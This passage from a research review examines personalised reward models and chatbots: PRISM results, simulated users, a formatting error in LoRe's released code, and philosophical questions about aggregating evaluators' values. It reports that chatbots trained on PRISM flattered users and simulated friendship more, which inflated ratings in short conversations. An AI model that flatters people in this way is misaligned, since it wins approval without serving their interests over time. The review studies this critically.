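Longer replies could account for most of the pooled model's advantage over the generic model and more than half of the personalised model's. First replies averaged about 355 characters for these two models, which were trained on PRISM, compared with 306 for the generic model and 262 for the prompted one. The odds of a reply being chosen were 1.57 times as high for each additional 100 characters. At that rate, the 49-character gap between the PRISM-trained models and the generic one would multiply the odds by about 1.25. The actual odds relative to the generic model were 1.31 for the pooled model and 1.46 for the personalised one.

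When Kirk and colleagues adjusted for reply length, the personalised model kept a significant advantage over the generic model, while the pooled model lost more of its advantage. This is some evidence that the individual terms did more than lengthen the replies.

The models trained on PRISM also flattered people more. An automated grader scored them 0.50 points higher for flattery on a ten-point scale, 0.63 higher for behaving like a friend, and 0.46 higher for giving specific, tailored content. Participants gave higher ratings to responses with more of each trait. With length and the other traits held constant, each extra point of flattery went with a rating 2.25 points higher, so the increase in flattery corresponds to about 1.1 rating points. The grader's comparison combined the two trained models, so it doesn't show whether flattery explains the 1.46-point gap between them.

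Flattery is a particular problem for tests of personalisation because it can look like a good fit to the individual. A chatbot that agrees with whatever its user says will please both an atheist and a believer without any information about either. Higher ratings in a short conversation don't show that a system serves someone well over months of use. Kirk and colleagues warn that flattery and simulated friendship may do harm over time.

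### Simulated users

Many researchers test personalised systems by having a language model play the user, which is much cheaper than recruiting people. Kirk and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. The model received the participant's demographics and descriptions of their values and preferred AI behaviour. In one version, it read the participant's four conversations and ranked them. In the other, it held its own conversations before ranking.

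Both versions of the simulated user reproduced the models' overall popularity well, with correlations of 0.99 and 0.98 between simulated and human scores. They did much worse on individual judgments. The simulated user picked the participant's favourite 40.1 per cent of the time when it read the participant's conversations and 32.3 per cent when it held its own. Chance would be 25 per cent, and participants' own consistency was 68.8 per cent. That consistency is a demanding standard for the second version, since real participants might also have chosen differently after a different conversation.

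Simulated users are therefore least reliable for comparing personalised and pooled models. Those that read the human conversations even ranked the pooled model above the personalised one. Those that held their own conversations ranked the first-listed model best in 44.9 per cent of trials and the last-listed model best in 7.2 per cent. For people, the figures were 24.1 and 28.6 per cent. If a study always listed the personalised model first, this bias could look like a large gain from personalisation.

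The simulated users also favoured familiar policy debates, such as universal basic income and remote work, while only the real participants brought up abortion, Israel–Palestine and British immigration. A test with simulated users may therefore leave out the subjects on which people differ most.

### Separating shared and individual preferences

A researcher can also test individual terms by removing them from a fitted model. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, built a reward model for this purpose. It splits person u's weights into a shared part w̄ and an individual deviation δ_u:

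r_u(x, y) = e(x, y)ᵀ V (w̄ + δ_u)

e(x, y) is the list of numbers a pretrained reward model produces for prompt x and reply y, and the columns of V define the basis functions. The weights can be negative, unlike LoRe's. Training penalises the size of the deviations δ_u, which makes the method a form of partial pooling. The strength of the shrinkage is chosen on validation data. Setting every δ_u to zero leaves a pooled model, and the resulting fall in accuracy measures how much the individual terms contributed.

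The main test used 200 people from Community Alignment, who had made a median of 225 comparisons in English. The pretrained reward model predicted 64.0 per cent of held-out choices, and the new model predicted about 67 per cent. Removing the individual terms changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The result was the same with nine penalty strengths, including no penalty, and when the analysis was restricted to the 37 people with at least 250 comparisons.

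Individual terms didn't improve predictions for newcomers either. For 60 people outside the training data, the shared preferences alone predicted 66.6 per cent of choices. When Eldagla and colleagues also fitted a deviation for each newcomer, accuracy was 65.4 per cent with five of that person's comparisons and 66.1 per cent with 50. The loss with five comparisons was no larger than the variation between runs.

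On PRISM, preferences fitted to one person predicted that person's choices no better than preferences fitted to someone else. Preferences shared across people raised accuracy from 59.0 per cent for the pretrained reward model to 63.3 per cent. However, the shared preferences from PRISM predicted only 59.8 per cent of choices in Community Alignment, compared with 63.6 per cent for the pretrained model. The shared preferences may therefore be specific to PRISM's evaluators, prompts and replies.

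### Planted differences

A null result could mean that there were no useful individual differences or that the method failed to find them. To test the method, Eldagla and colleagues created 60 artificial users who liked and disliked different concepts, and had them judge the same pool of replies. At least two users disagreed on 37 per cent of the pairs. The best single set of preferences predicted 52.2 per cent of held-out choices, while each user's own fitted preferences predicted 91.1 per cent.

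They also added an artificial disagreement to PRISM's data. They chose one direction in the reward model's numerical representation of replies, removed people's existing preferences along it, and gave two groups of users opposite preferences. With about 15 comparisons per user, individual preferences predicted 87.7 per cent of choices and shared preferences predicted 57.3 per cent. The method can therefore find strong individual differences with as little data as PRISM provides.

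Real differences are probably weaker than the planted ones. The smallest planted signal was half the size of the typical difference between two replies in PRISM. Eldagla and colleagues report no tests of weaker signals and acknowledge that they could have missed faint preferences. Even the planted preferences were hard to recover, as the method matched only about half of the artificial users to their own preferences rather than another user's.

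Neither test shows whether the representation captures the features that people disagree about. In both, the planted preferences depended on the same numbers that the method used for its predictions. If those numbers are the same for a respectful religious reply and a preachy one, reweighting them can't recover a preference between the two. The study used only one pretrained reward model and left its representation fixed. Its individual terms are also linear, so they can't represent someone who likes warmth only when the subject is grief.

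### A formatting error in LoRe's code

Eldagla and colleagues also compared their method with LoRe and found a serious error in the code that Bose and colleagues had released. The code stored each preferred reply as plain text but each rejected reply as a list, so formatting the replies for the reward model added square brackets, quotation marks and commas to the rejected ones. A model could therefore identify the rejected reply by its punctuation in both the training and test data.

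According to Eldagla and colleagues, correcting this error reduced accuracy on held-out choices from about 0.98 to about 0.59, no better than the pretrained reward model. They say private correspondence with the LoRe team indicates that the error explains why LoRe's published accuracies are higher than theirs. The error also made all the basis functions converge on the one difference that revealed the formatting, so the basis couldn't describe differences between people.

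The mistake was in preparing the data, so it doesn't invalidate LoRe's mathematics, but the inflated accuracies are not evidence that individual weights help. On the corrected Community Alignment data, LoRe predicted 99.5 per cent of the training choices but only 61 per cent of the held-out ones, a clear sign of overfitting. With a single basis function, which leaves no individual differences to fit, it performed almost as well as the pretrained model.

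This comparison supports shrinkage more strongly than it counts against individual weights. Eldagla and colleagues tuned the penalties in their own model but ran LoRe without its penalty. They describe this as the most favourable setting for LoRe, because its penalty pulls the basis towards the pretrained reward model rather than the average evaluator.

### Gains depend on the baseline

Ryan and colleagues tested several methods on real users of PRISM and of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous chatbots. They selected users with at least five comparisons and kept pairs on which five language models tended to disagree. These choices should favour personalisation. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the accuracies on PRISM were:

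| Method | Information about the user | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Language model as judge | None | 52.8% |
| Language model as judge, with SynthesizeMe | Persona and past choices | 55.2% |
| PAL | Weights on prototypes | 54.2% |
| VPL | Latent vector | 58.2% |
| Pooled reward model | None | 64.3% |
| Pooled reward model, with personas | Persona | 63.1% |

SynthesizeMe helped a language model that had no training on the dataset, but an ordinary pooled reward model did much better. The pooled model had the advantage of learning from the full dataset, because it doesn't need several answers from each person, while PAL and VPL learned from a smaller selection. The last two rows make a fairer comparison, and personas made no clear difference in them. Across both datasets and three model sizes, personas with or without examples sometimes raised the pooled model's accuracy and sometimes lowered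 it, always within the margin of error.

SynthesizeMe's accuracy on Chatbot Arena also rose by about 0.8 percentage points for each additional comparison a user supplied, up to 15 comparisons. Some of this gain may reflect what users of the site generally like, since one person's choices also carry information about common taste. Giving the language model someone else's choices could measure this effect. The personas were only moderately specific to the user. For the largest model, a persona matched the user's own stated preferences in 56 per cent of cases, compared with 46 to 47 per cent for a random user's.

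*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao et al., 2026) reports larger gains on pairs of answers designed to differ in how well they suit one person. For each question from a real user, the language model Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that met a list of what the user wanted and another that avoided meeting it. VPL beat a pooled Bradley–Terry model by 9.8 percentage points on questions about lifestyle and 6.1 points on society, but trailed it by 1.1 points on the arts. PAL performed at about chance.

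These gains may not come from knowing the user, because Ma and colleagues leave users' histories out of the models' input by default, and each user asked only one question. Adding the histories directly made the reward models less accurate. Having a separate model first turn the histories into a list of likely requirements restored or improved performance.

Human annotators who were not the users also found the rejected answers slightly less helpful, scoring them between 4.30 and 4.55 out of 5, compared with 4.89 to 4.97 for the preferred answers. This may be one reason models with no information about the user could reach 76 per cent accuracy. Ma and colleagues attribute such results to an overlap between personal requirements and widely shared standards.

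The baseline and the kind of user account for much of the difference between the results:

| Study | Users | Baseline | Effect of individual terms or information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raj | Real, from PRISM | One shared calibration | Error in predicted ratings fell by 5.9 to 8.6%, but the order of replies stayed the same |
| Kirk and colleagues | Real, from PRISM | Chatbot trained on pooled preferences | Ratings rose by 1.46 points in 100 |
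| Ryan and colleagues | Real, from PRISM | Language model with no training on PRISM | Accuracy rose by 2.4 points |
| Ryan and colleagues | Real, from PRISM | Pooled reward model trained on PRISM | No clear change |
| Ma and colleagues | Real questions, with preferences built from stated requirements | Pooled reward model | From −1.1 to +9.8 points for VPL |
| Eldagla and colleagues | Real, from Community Alignment | Shared part of the same model | Change of less than 0.1 points |
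| Eldagla and colleagues | Artificial | One set of preferences for everyone | Accuracy rose by 38.9 points |

The gain is largest where the researchers constructed the disagreement. Studies of real users that compare against a well-trained pooled model find small gains or none. According to Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) similarly found in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* that baselines without personalisation often match or exceed personalised methods, both in predicting choices and in the quality of the chatbot's replies. Kang contrasts this with two studies that report gains, but one of them is the LoRe paper.

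Better predictions also don't guarantee better replies. Ma and colleagues ranked six reward models by accuracy on their benchmark and by how well each selected the best of 16 replies. The rank correlation between the two was only 0.26. It was 0.37 when they instead used the reward models to train a chatbot. Both correlations were higher than those for Ryan and colleagues' benchmark, but six models are too few for either to be strong evidence of a relationship.

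### When diverse users help

Kang's theory describes when a system can learn individual preferences efficiently. As in LoRe, the theory models each user's score for a reply as a weighted sum of shared features.

The system has to learn both the features and each user's weights, λ_i for user i, from people's choices. Suppose it has the weights right but its features are wrong by an amount g. User i's score is then wrong by λ_i · g, and the average squared error across users is

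E[(λ_i · g)²] = gᵀ G g, where G = E[λ_i λ_iᵀ]

If this average is zero, nobody's choices reveal the mistake. Kang's user-diversity condition requires the average to be positive for every mistake that would lead the system to recommend a worse reply. The condition holds if G has full rank, meaning users' weights together span the feature space.

For example, suppose the features are warmth and religious content, and everyone gives warmth a weight of 1 and religious content a weight of 0. A mistake about which replies are religious, g = (0, 1), has no effect on anyone's scores, so people's choices can't correct it. If half the users give religious content a weight of −1 instead, the average squared error is 0.5 × 0² + 0.5 × (−1)² = 0.5, and their choices will reveal the mistake.

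Kang measures a system's performance by its regret, the total utility that users lose when it recommends something other than their best reply. If the diversity condition and some further assumptions hold, a simple learning method keeps regret below a fixed limit, however long the system runs. Kang proves that if the diversity condition fails, regret grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of interactions for every method in a broad class.

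This explains how diverse users can help a system learn features, but it doesn't show that individual weights will predict better than a pooled model. For example, if there is only one feature and everyone gives it a weight of 1, then G equals 1 and the condition holds, but one pooled model fits everyone. A diverse population can also improve a pooled model by helping it learn features that a uniform population would never reveal. This may partly explain why pooled training worked well in PRISM-X.

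It is also unclear how necessary the diversity condition is. Kang's theorem for data that a developer has already collected gives a similarly fast rate of learning, but user diversity isn't among its stated assumptions. It does assume that every user's best reply beats the next best by at least a fixed margin. Together with the other technical assumptions, this seems to rule out the mistakes that the diversity condition is meant to prevent. Real users are often nearly indifferent between good replies, so the margin is a strong assumption.

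The evidence for the theory comes from simulations. In the main one, ten artificial users gave 400,000 answers, about 40,000 each, and regret levelled off in the first half of the run. The simulated population satisfied the diversity condition, so the run doesn't show what happens when the condition fails. It also gives little guidance on how much a system can learn from a PRISM participant's few dozen answers.

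### Why the gains are small

People probably have differences worth modelling, even though the simplest explanation is that they mostly want the same things from a chatbot. PRISM's participants, for example, openly disagreed about human-like behaviour and guardrails. Eldagla and colleagues divided Community Alignment's evaluators into two halves and fitted shared preferences to each. Preferences from one half predicted the other half's choices almost as well as that half's own preferences did. This shows only that the two halves had similar averages, as random halves of a deeply divided population also would.

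More specifically, most comparisons may not involve those differences. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one comparison in five splits people 60 to 40, and everyone agrees on the rest. A pooled model that follows the majority gets 60 per cent of the contested comparisons right. If individual terms raised this to 75 per cent, overall accuracy would rise by only 3 percentage points. That is still much more than Eldagla and colleagues found, so their individual terms must have improved predictions very little even on contested comparisons, unless such comparisons were rare.

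Prompts may also provide some of the same information as individual terms. PRISM's participants chose their own subjects, and someone who asks for help preparing a sermon has already revealed something about what they want. Kirk and colleagues suggest that their pooled model may have learned such patterns. A cleaner test would use only prompts that many people judged, which Community Alignment includes, and report accuracy separately for the pairs of responses on which they disagreed.

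Too little data per person is a plausible reason for the weak results on PRISM. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) notes that reward functions learned from limited and narrow feedback tend to overfit, and *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about new users. This explanation is less convincing for Community Alignment, where people with over 250 comparisons gained nothing either. But even 225 comparisons leave only about 135 for training, or 17 for each of the eight weights in the fitted model, which may be too few to detect a weak preference.

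A poor representation could explain why more data didn't help. Eldagla and colleagues took their representation from a reward model trained to predict a single score, and that training may have discarded features on which people differ. *Test-Time Personalization* (2026) gives some support for this. On LaMP-4, a benchmark for writing headlines in a particular author's style, a fixed pretrained representation couldn't distinguish users' preferences, and the network had to be adapted to each user. Performance fell below chance when the method represented a text by the network's output at the text's last word fragment instead of averaging over the whole text. Eldagla and colleagues also used the last fragment, but their network was trained to judge replies at that point, so it may not fail in the same way.

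PRISM-X is consistent with this explanation, since it trained the network itself and found a small individual gain. But it also differed in its data, participants and measure of success. Fitting both a fixed and an adaptable network to the same people's answers would separate the effect of the representation from the effect of the data.

Developers could collect far more data per person by inferring preferences from chat histories than by asking for ratings, but people are less comfortable with inference. PRISM-X participants rated the acceptability of methods that rely on explicit answers at 74.2 out of 100, compared with 52.5 for methods that infer preferences from other information. They found stated preferences and ratings of replies the most acceptable sources, and physiological responses and psychological traits the least. Chat history came in between because participants found it useful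 but felt it gave them less control. They had all volunteered for two studies that asked for their explicit judgments, so other users may object less to passive methods or be less willing to answer questions.

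## Whether differences between people are errors or values

Suppose a model shows that evaluators differ in some stable way. The developer still has to decide whether the people far from the average are mistaken. The model can't settle this, because researchers use the same formula in both cases:

θ_j ~ Normal(μ, t²)

In a measurement model, μ is the correct answer and θ_j is evaluator j's reading of it, so the deviation θ_j − μ is an error. Astronomers use the formula this way when they average several observers' estimates of a star's position. In a preference model, θ_j is what evaluator j wants and μ is just the average of what people want, so the deviation is part of what the developer is trying to learn.

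For example, suppose 1,000 evaluators value religious content at 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1 between people, and each has answered enough questions to make choice noise negligible. The standard error of the mean is 1/√1000, or about 0.03. With 100,000 evaluators it would be 0.003, but the standard deviation between people would still be 1, and about 31 per cent would dislike religious content. If there is one correct answer and people's errors are independent, 1,000 evaluators are enough to estimate it closely. If the differences are values, adding evaluators describes the disagreement more accurately but doesn't reduce it.

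Shrinkage also means different things under the two readings. In an earlier example, partial pooling moved an evaluator's estimated liking for warm replies from 2.0 to 0.8, in a population with a mean of 0.5. In a preference model, 0.8 is a better guess than 2.0 at what that evaluator wants, and the shrinkage doesn't imply that the evaluator should want something else. In a measurement model, the best estimate of the correct answer is 0.5 for everyone, and an individual's deviation is only evidence of that person's reliability.

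### Models that treat disagreement as error

The standard measurement model for categories comes from medicine, where several doctors may record different facts about the same patient. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, designed it to estimate the true answers and each observer's error rates together. The fitting procedure alternates between the two, much as the one for mixture models does. Given the error rates, the probability that an item's true category is k is

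P(true category is k | labels) ∝ π_k × ∏_j θ_j(k, label_j)

where π_k is how common category k is, and θ_j(k, label_j) is the probability that observer j gives that label when the truth is k.

*The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives an example in which the model overrules a majority of annotators. Category 1 covers 20 per cent of items and category 2 covers 80 per cent. Two annotators choose category 1 and a third chooses category 2. Those three labels have probabilities of 0.75, 0.65 and 0.1 if the truth is category 1, and 0.40, 0.30 and 0.8 if it is category 2. Multiplying each category's share of items by its three label probabilities gives 0.00975 for category 1 and 0.0768 for category 2, so the probability of category 1 is only 0.11. It is this low because the first two annotators often choose category 1 by mistake and the third rarely misses it.

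Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Crowdsourcing with Item Difficulty*, add a population distribution for the raters' accuracies and let some items be harder than others. They tested the model on five dentists' ratings of about 4,000 X-rays and on nearly 200 online workers' judgments of sentence pairs. On both datasets, the version that predicted best included item difficulty.

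In the basic version of these models, the ratings fit the hypothesis that nearly everyone is wrong as well as they fit the hypothesis that nearly everyone is right, like the mirror-image explanations of behaviour that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. The models therefore need a further assumption to rule out the first hypothesis, and Han and colleagues assume that every rater does better than chance. That is reasonable for dental X-rays, where a dentist can check it by examining the tooth. Nobody has a comparable check for the morality of abortion, so an analyst who applied the model there would be assuming that most people's moral judgment is sound.

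### Testing for a shared answer key

Anthropologists face a related problem when they interview people about an unfamiliar culture. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) proposed cultural consensus theory, which estimates the answers a culture shares and how well each person knows them. It also tests whether a shared set of answers exists.

Suppose person i knows the answer to a share D_i of the questions and guesses the rest. On yes-or-no questions, two people who answer independently match with probability

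P(i and j match) = (1 + D_i × D_j) / 2

Suppose the three pairs among three people match on 86, 72.5 and 70 per cent of questions. The products of each pair's competences are then 0.72, 0.45 and 0.40, and the only positive competences that fit are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. The analyst can therefore work out who knows most from agreement alone, then weight people's answers by competence to estimate the answer key.

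Romney and colleagues checked the method on 41 students who took a 40-question general knowledge test. The competences estimated from agreement correlated at 0.93 with those based on the real answers, and the method got 39 of the 40 answers right. The exception was a statement that Burton was the surname of the star of *Spartacus*, which most students wrongly believed.

The test for a shared key uses factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities that explain who agrees with whom. If everyone draws on the same key, one quantity, competence, should explain far more than any other and be positive for everyone. In Guatemala, 24 people classified 27 diseases as contagious or not. The leading factor explained 69 per cent of the variance and the next explained 8 per cent, so the data passed the test. When 23 people said which diseases needed cold medicines, the first two factors explained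 23 and 20 per cent, and 11 people had negative values on the leading factor. Analysing the other 12 separately didn't reveal a shared key either. Romney and colleagues concluded that these people had no coherent set of shared beliefs about hot and cold medicines.

Passing the test doesn't show that the shared answers are true. The method classified every disease with more than 99.99 per cent confidence, but that confidence was about what the group believed, and 17 of the 24 people wrongly said polio was not contagious. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) notes that cultural consensus models assume the consensus answer is correct.

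Romney and colleagues say their model isn't suitable for "idiosyncratic preferences", but they mention a study of the ways of disciplining children that people considered appropriate. On a question like that, the model's "competence" score measures conformity. In a community that approves of hitting children, a parent who objects on principle would get a lower score, just like a parent who didn't know the local customs.

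Later models allow more than one answer key. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (Gürkan and Suchow, 2023) infers the number of keys from the data and assumes that each person answers according to one of them. Some people, for example, may see a good leader as decisive and others as collaborative. Gürkan and Suchow call such a shared answer an intersubjective truth, because the consensus makes it true. Who leads a group, unlike how much an ox weighs, depends on whom the group's members treat as leader. *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI* (2024) applies a model with several keys to attitudes towards AI.

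*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) instead uses groups that the analyst already knows, and gives each group its own correct label for each item. In a simulation of 150 annotators, a fifth belonged to a minority that disagreed with the majority on some items. The model's estimates of annotators' competence correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for an earlier model that assumed one correct label per item. A developer using the earlier model might wrongly dismiss minority annotators as careless.

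| Model | Correct answers to each question | Who counts as mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| Dawid and Skene | One | Anyone who departs from it |
| Romney and colleagues | One for the whole culture | Members who depart from it |
| Ivey and colleagues | One for each known group | Anyone who departs from their own group's answer |
| Gürkan and Suchow | One for each inferred group | Anyone who departs from their own group's answer |
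| Hierarchical preference model | One for each person | Nobody, apart from choice noise |

Data can show that a single answer key fits badly, but not whether two keys are both correct. If one group of evaluators believed that vaccines were dangerous, Ivey and colleagues' model would record "dangerous" as that group's true label. It would also treat a member who sincerely disagreed as a source of noise.

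Researchers who collect labels for training language models have the same debate. *Data Annotations as Pedagogical Hints* (2026) contrasts prescriptive annotation, which assumes one correct label, with descriptive annotation, which allows several. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) recommends deciding how subjective a task is before deciding how to handle disagreement. This is sensible but often difficult. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) points out that the boundary between subjective and objective tasks is poorly defined, and that people disagree even about parts of speech and medical diagnoses. A single reward model may also need to treat some differences as taste and others as error. An evaluator who likes short replies has an unusual taste, while one who prefers a reply with the wrong dose of a medicine has made a mistake. Moral disagreements, such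 as how far a chatbot should respect a user's risky choice, are the hard ones to classify.

### Three philosophical readings of the mean

The nature of a moral deviation depends partly on metaethics, the philosophical study of what moral judgments are about and whether they can be true.

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. Björnsson and Francén Olinder, in *Enoch's Defense of Robust Meta-Ethical Realism*, describe a strong version, defended by the philosopher David Enoch, in which moral judgments represent objective facts. A realist could write evaluator j's judgment as

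θ_j = M + b + e_j

where M is the moral truth, b is an error that everyone shares and e_j is j's own error. The population mean is then M + b, so it equals the truth only if the shared error is zero. A realist therefore has no reason to defer to the average as such, and can think that a lone dissenter is right. Realism also doesn't require every moral question to have a single answer, so some of the spread may be harmless variation.

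One of Enoch's arguments for moral realism starts from how people should handle conflict. If two friends want to do different things on a free afternoon, it's fair to compromise or toss a coin, but if one wants to do something cruel, the other shouldn't compromise. Moral disputes seem to resemble disputes about facts, in which people may also refuse to compromise. An opponent of realism can reply that people do the same with the values they care about most, without needing an independent truth to justify it.

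Relativists hold that moral claims are true or false only relative to a standard, such as a society's code. Gilbert Harman, a prominent defender of the view, compared this with motion, which is always relative to a frame of reference. For a relativist about societies, each group's mean is evidence of that group's standard. A difference between two groups' means isn't an error by either group, but a member can still be wrong about what the group's own code requires. For a relativist about individuals, each person's stable θ_j may be correct for that person. Tersman (2026), in *Notes to Moral Disagreement*, describes how such a relativist could say that two people's moral sentences have different truth conditions. But then the two sentences don't contradict each other, although people arguing about the death penalty certainly think their claims do.

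Constructivists hold that moral truths are whatever follows from a suitable procedure or point of view. For John Rawls, the principles of justice are those that free and equal people would choose without knowing their own place in society. The mean of people's present opinions doesn't establish what they would choose, though it may be useful information for people carrying out the procedure. Sharon Street starts from each person's own values and asks what follows from them. She accepts that an ideally coherent Caligula who valued torturing people for fun would have a reason to do it. On her view, some differences between people's values could remain even if everyone reasoned perfectly.

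According to *The Specification Trap* (2025), aligning an AI system with morality is a problem of estimation if realism is true, and of implementing the right procedure if constructivism is true. But realism doesn't provide a way to infer the moral facts from behaviour, and realists disagree about what those facts are. The choice of a constructive procedure is also disputed.

### Whether agreement is evidence of moral truth

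A realist might hope that the mean is good evidence of the correct value. If 101 people answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. Condorcet proved the general result in the eighteenth century, and cultural consensus theory relies on similar reasoning.

The argument depends heavily on the evaluators' errors being independent. If the 1,000 evaluators, with a standard deviation of 1 between them, also share an error from a common upbringing with a standard deviation of 0.3, the uncertainty about the moral truth is √(0.3² + 0.03²), or about 0.3. That is about as much as 11 people with independent errors would leave, and adding more evaluators can't reduce it below 0.3. The answers don't reveal the shared error, because it moves everyone in the same direction, just as a different moral truth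 would. Passonneau and Carpenter similarly point out that two annotators who always give the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question agree perfectly.

People seem especially likely to share errors in their moral judgments. In Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' theory of moral learning, children adopt their caregivers' values, which would produce agreement whether or not those values were right. Agreement between societies that developed separately is better evidence that a value is right than agreement within one society. But evolution could also explain that agreement. For example, all humans may care about their own children because this concern helped those children survive. A moral realist can answer that a belief produced by evolution may still be true, as beliefs about nearby predators usually are. But predators affect survival directly, and it is much less clear that moral truths do.

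### Whether disagreement is evidence against it

People have used moral disagreement to argue against objective morality since antiquity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) cites Sextus Empiricus, who inferred from people's different views of what is good and bad that nothing is good or bad by nature. According to a modern version of the argument, if there were moral facts that people could discover, long debate should have brought more agreement than it has.

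A common reply is that people mostly disagree about non-moral facts, as Ruth and Omar did when they valued a patient's recovery equally but had different beliefs about the treatment. A survey can partly test this reply by asking people to assume the same facts. Suppose the stable variance in support for the death penalty is 1.0, and falls to 0.6 when everyone is told to assume that the penalty deters no murders and that the courts never convict an innocent person. Fixing these facts then removes 40 per cent of the variance, whereas it would remove all of it if people disagreed only about these facts.

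The remaining 0.6 could still come from beliefs that the survey didn't mention. Someone may oppose executions because they believe God forbids them. That is a factual belief, but asking a believer to assume that God doesn't exist may change so much else in their thinking that their answer is hard to interpret.

Other evidence suggests that the reply explains only some disagreements. According to Canal-U's *The Persistence of Moral Disagreement*, a lecture abstract, several studies comparing cultural groups suggest that disagreement would persist among rational, impartial people who knew all the relevant facts. *An Alternative to Relativism* suggests that such people could still disagree about whether the death penalty is immoral even if it deters crime, and whether it is wrong to kill animals instantly and painlessly for food. A dissertation, *The Argument From Moral Disagreement* (2023),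 also rejects the defence that people on opposite sides really share the same moral values.

Persistent disagreement doesn't refute realism, however. Self-interest and loyalty can distort moral judgment even when everyone knows the facts, and some truths may be very hard to discover. Enoch (2008) examines several versions of the argument from disagreement in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?* He finds that some clearly fail and that the others pose a challenge, but that realists have no reason to think they can't meet it. Prabhpal Singh extends the defence to disagreement among moral philosophers and argues that neither agreement nor disagreement counts against realism. If he is right, a larger estimate of the spread in people's values is not by itself a reason to doubt realism.

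### What people would want if they knew more

De Font-Reaulx asks what an AI should do for a person who values smoking only because they falsely believe it is almost harmless. The AI could help the person smoke, or it could act on what they would want if they had accurate beliefs. Ideal-advisor theories in philosophy favour the second option. They hold that what is good for a person is what a fully informed, clear-thinking version of that person would want for the actual person, which can differ from what the informed version would want for themselves. For example, a fully informed smoker would not need a leaflet about the risks, but would want the uninformed smoker to read it.

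In 2004, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed applying a similar idea to everyone. His coherent extrapolated volition is, roughly, what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. An AI following it would act where these extrapolated wishes agreed. In a hierarchical model, the AI would replace each θ_j with an extrapolated θ*_j and act on the questions where the spread of θ* was small.

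The proposal is most useful if reflection leads people to agree. The philosopher Michael Smith thought that fully rational people would converge, partly because moral argument has tended to produce agreement in the past. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* examines that historical claim. The claim is open to doubt because conquest, migration and state schooling can also make a population's values more alike, without anyone reasoning better. Margit Sutrop writes that even knowledgeable and rational people can't be expected to reach unanimous moral judgments.

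Better information can also increase disagreement. Suppose two people oppose a tax, one because she thinks it will slow economic growth and the other because he thinks taxation is theft. If both learn that the tax won't affect growth, she may come to support it while he remains opposed. More generally, if c_j is the change that reflection makes to person j's value, the new variance is

Var(θ*) = Var(θ) + Var(c) + 2 × Cov(θ, c)

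If people's original values have a variance of 1 and the changes they make on reflection have a variance of 0.25, a correlation of −0.5 between the original values and the changes lowers the variance of values to 0.75, while a correlation of +0.5 raises it to 1.75. Values therefore converge only if reflection moves people mostly towards one another.

Researchers can test small steps of this process. They could predict how a person's answers will change, give that person accurate information and time to think, and then ask again. They could also measure whether the spread across people shrinks. But nobody can observe what a fully informed and rational person would say, so researchers can't check the complete extrapolation against held-out answers the way they can check a model of current preferences. Someone committed to convergence can also attribute any remaining disagreement to participants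 not being informed or rational enough, which makes convergence an assumption that no result could count against.

Another problem is explaining why idealised preferences should have authority over actual ones. Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, considers what he calls the natural answer, that people judge better under better conditions, just as they read a clock better in good light. This works if there is an independent fact about what is good, but not if the idealised preferences themselves make things good. Someone who holds the latter view needs another reason to idealise by, say, ten years of study rather than a week of prayer. People who disagree about values will probably disagree about that choice too, and *The Specification Trap* argues that preferences about how to resolve value conflicts are themselves values, subject to the same disagreement.

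### From a group mean to a norm

In their model of the Moral Machine, Kim and colleagues call a group's average weights its "group norm". "Norm" can mean what people in a group typically think or what they ought to do, and the model estimates only the first. Suppose it estimates that respondents in one country give children's lives 0.8 more weight than adults' lives on average. To conclude that self-driving cars sold there should do the same, we need another premise, such as that cars should follow the average judgment of people in the country where they drive. That premise is a moral claim, and data on what people think can't establish it without some further moral assumption.

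A developer might follow the group for several reasons, and they call for different statistics. If the reason is that the group's members are good judges of morality, it makes sense to give the most reliable ones more weight, as Dawid and Skene's model does. If the reason is that everyone affected has an equal claim to influence the system, the developer should count people equally, including those whom a consensus model would score as incompetent. If the reason is that a shared convention prevents accidents, as with driving on the left, the most common answer may be better than the average.

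These choices can reverse a decision. Suppose six evaluators say that a chatbot should comply with a request and four say that it shouldn't. If their votes count equally, the chatbot should comply. But suppose a measurement model estimates that each of the six is right 60 per cent of the time and each of the four 95 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent and neither answer is more likely in advance, the odds in favour of refusing are (0.95 / 0.05)⁴ / (0.60 / 0.40)⁶, or more than 11,000 to 1. However, if the model estimated reliability from how often people agreed with the consensus on other moral questions, the four may be more conventional than the six rather than more accurate.

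People also disagree about which premise is right. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) argues that because people disagree about values and about how to resolve those disagreements, it is rational to be uncertain about what an AI system should be aligned with. The paper also points out that an AI system has to respect law and politeness as well as morality, and that people may disagree about how to weigh these other reasons against moral ones.

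## Whose values count in a shared decision

A developer who counts everyone equally must still decide who "everyone" is, and recruitment often settles this by default. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) lists the usual sources of evaluators: crowdwork sites such as Mechanical Turk, companies such as Upwork and Scale AI, and websites built for a single study. A hierarchical model fitted to these people's answers describes the population they came from, which may differ a great deal from the people an AI system will affect.

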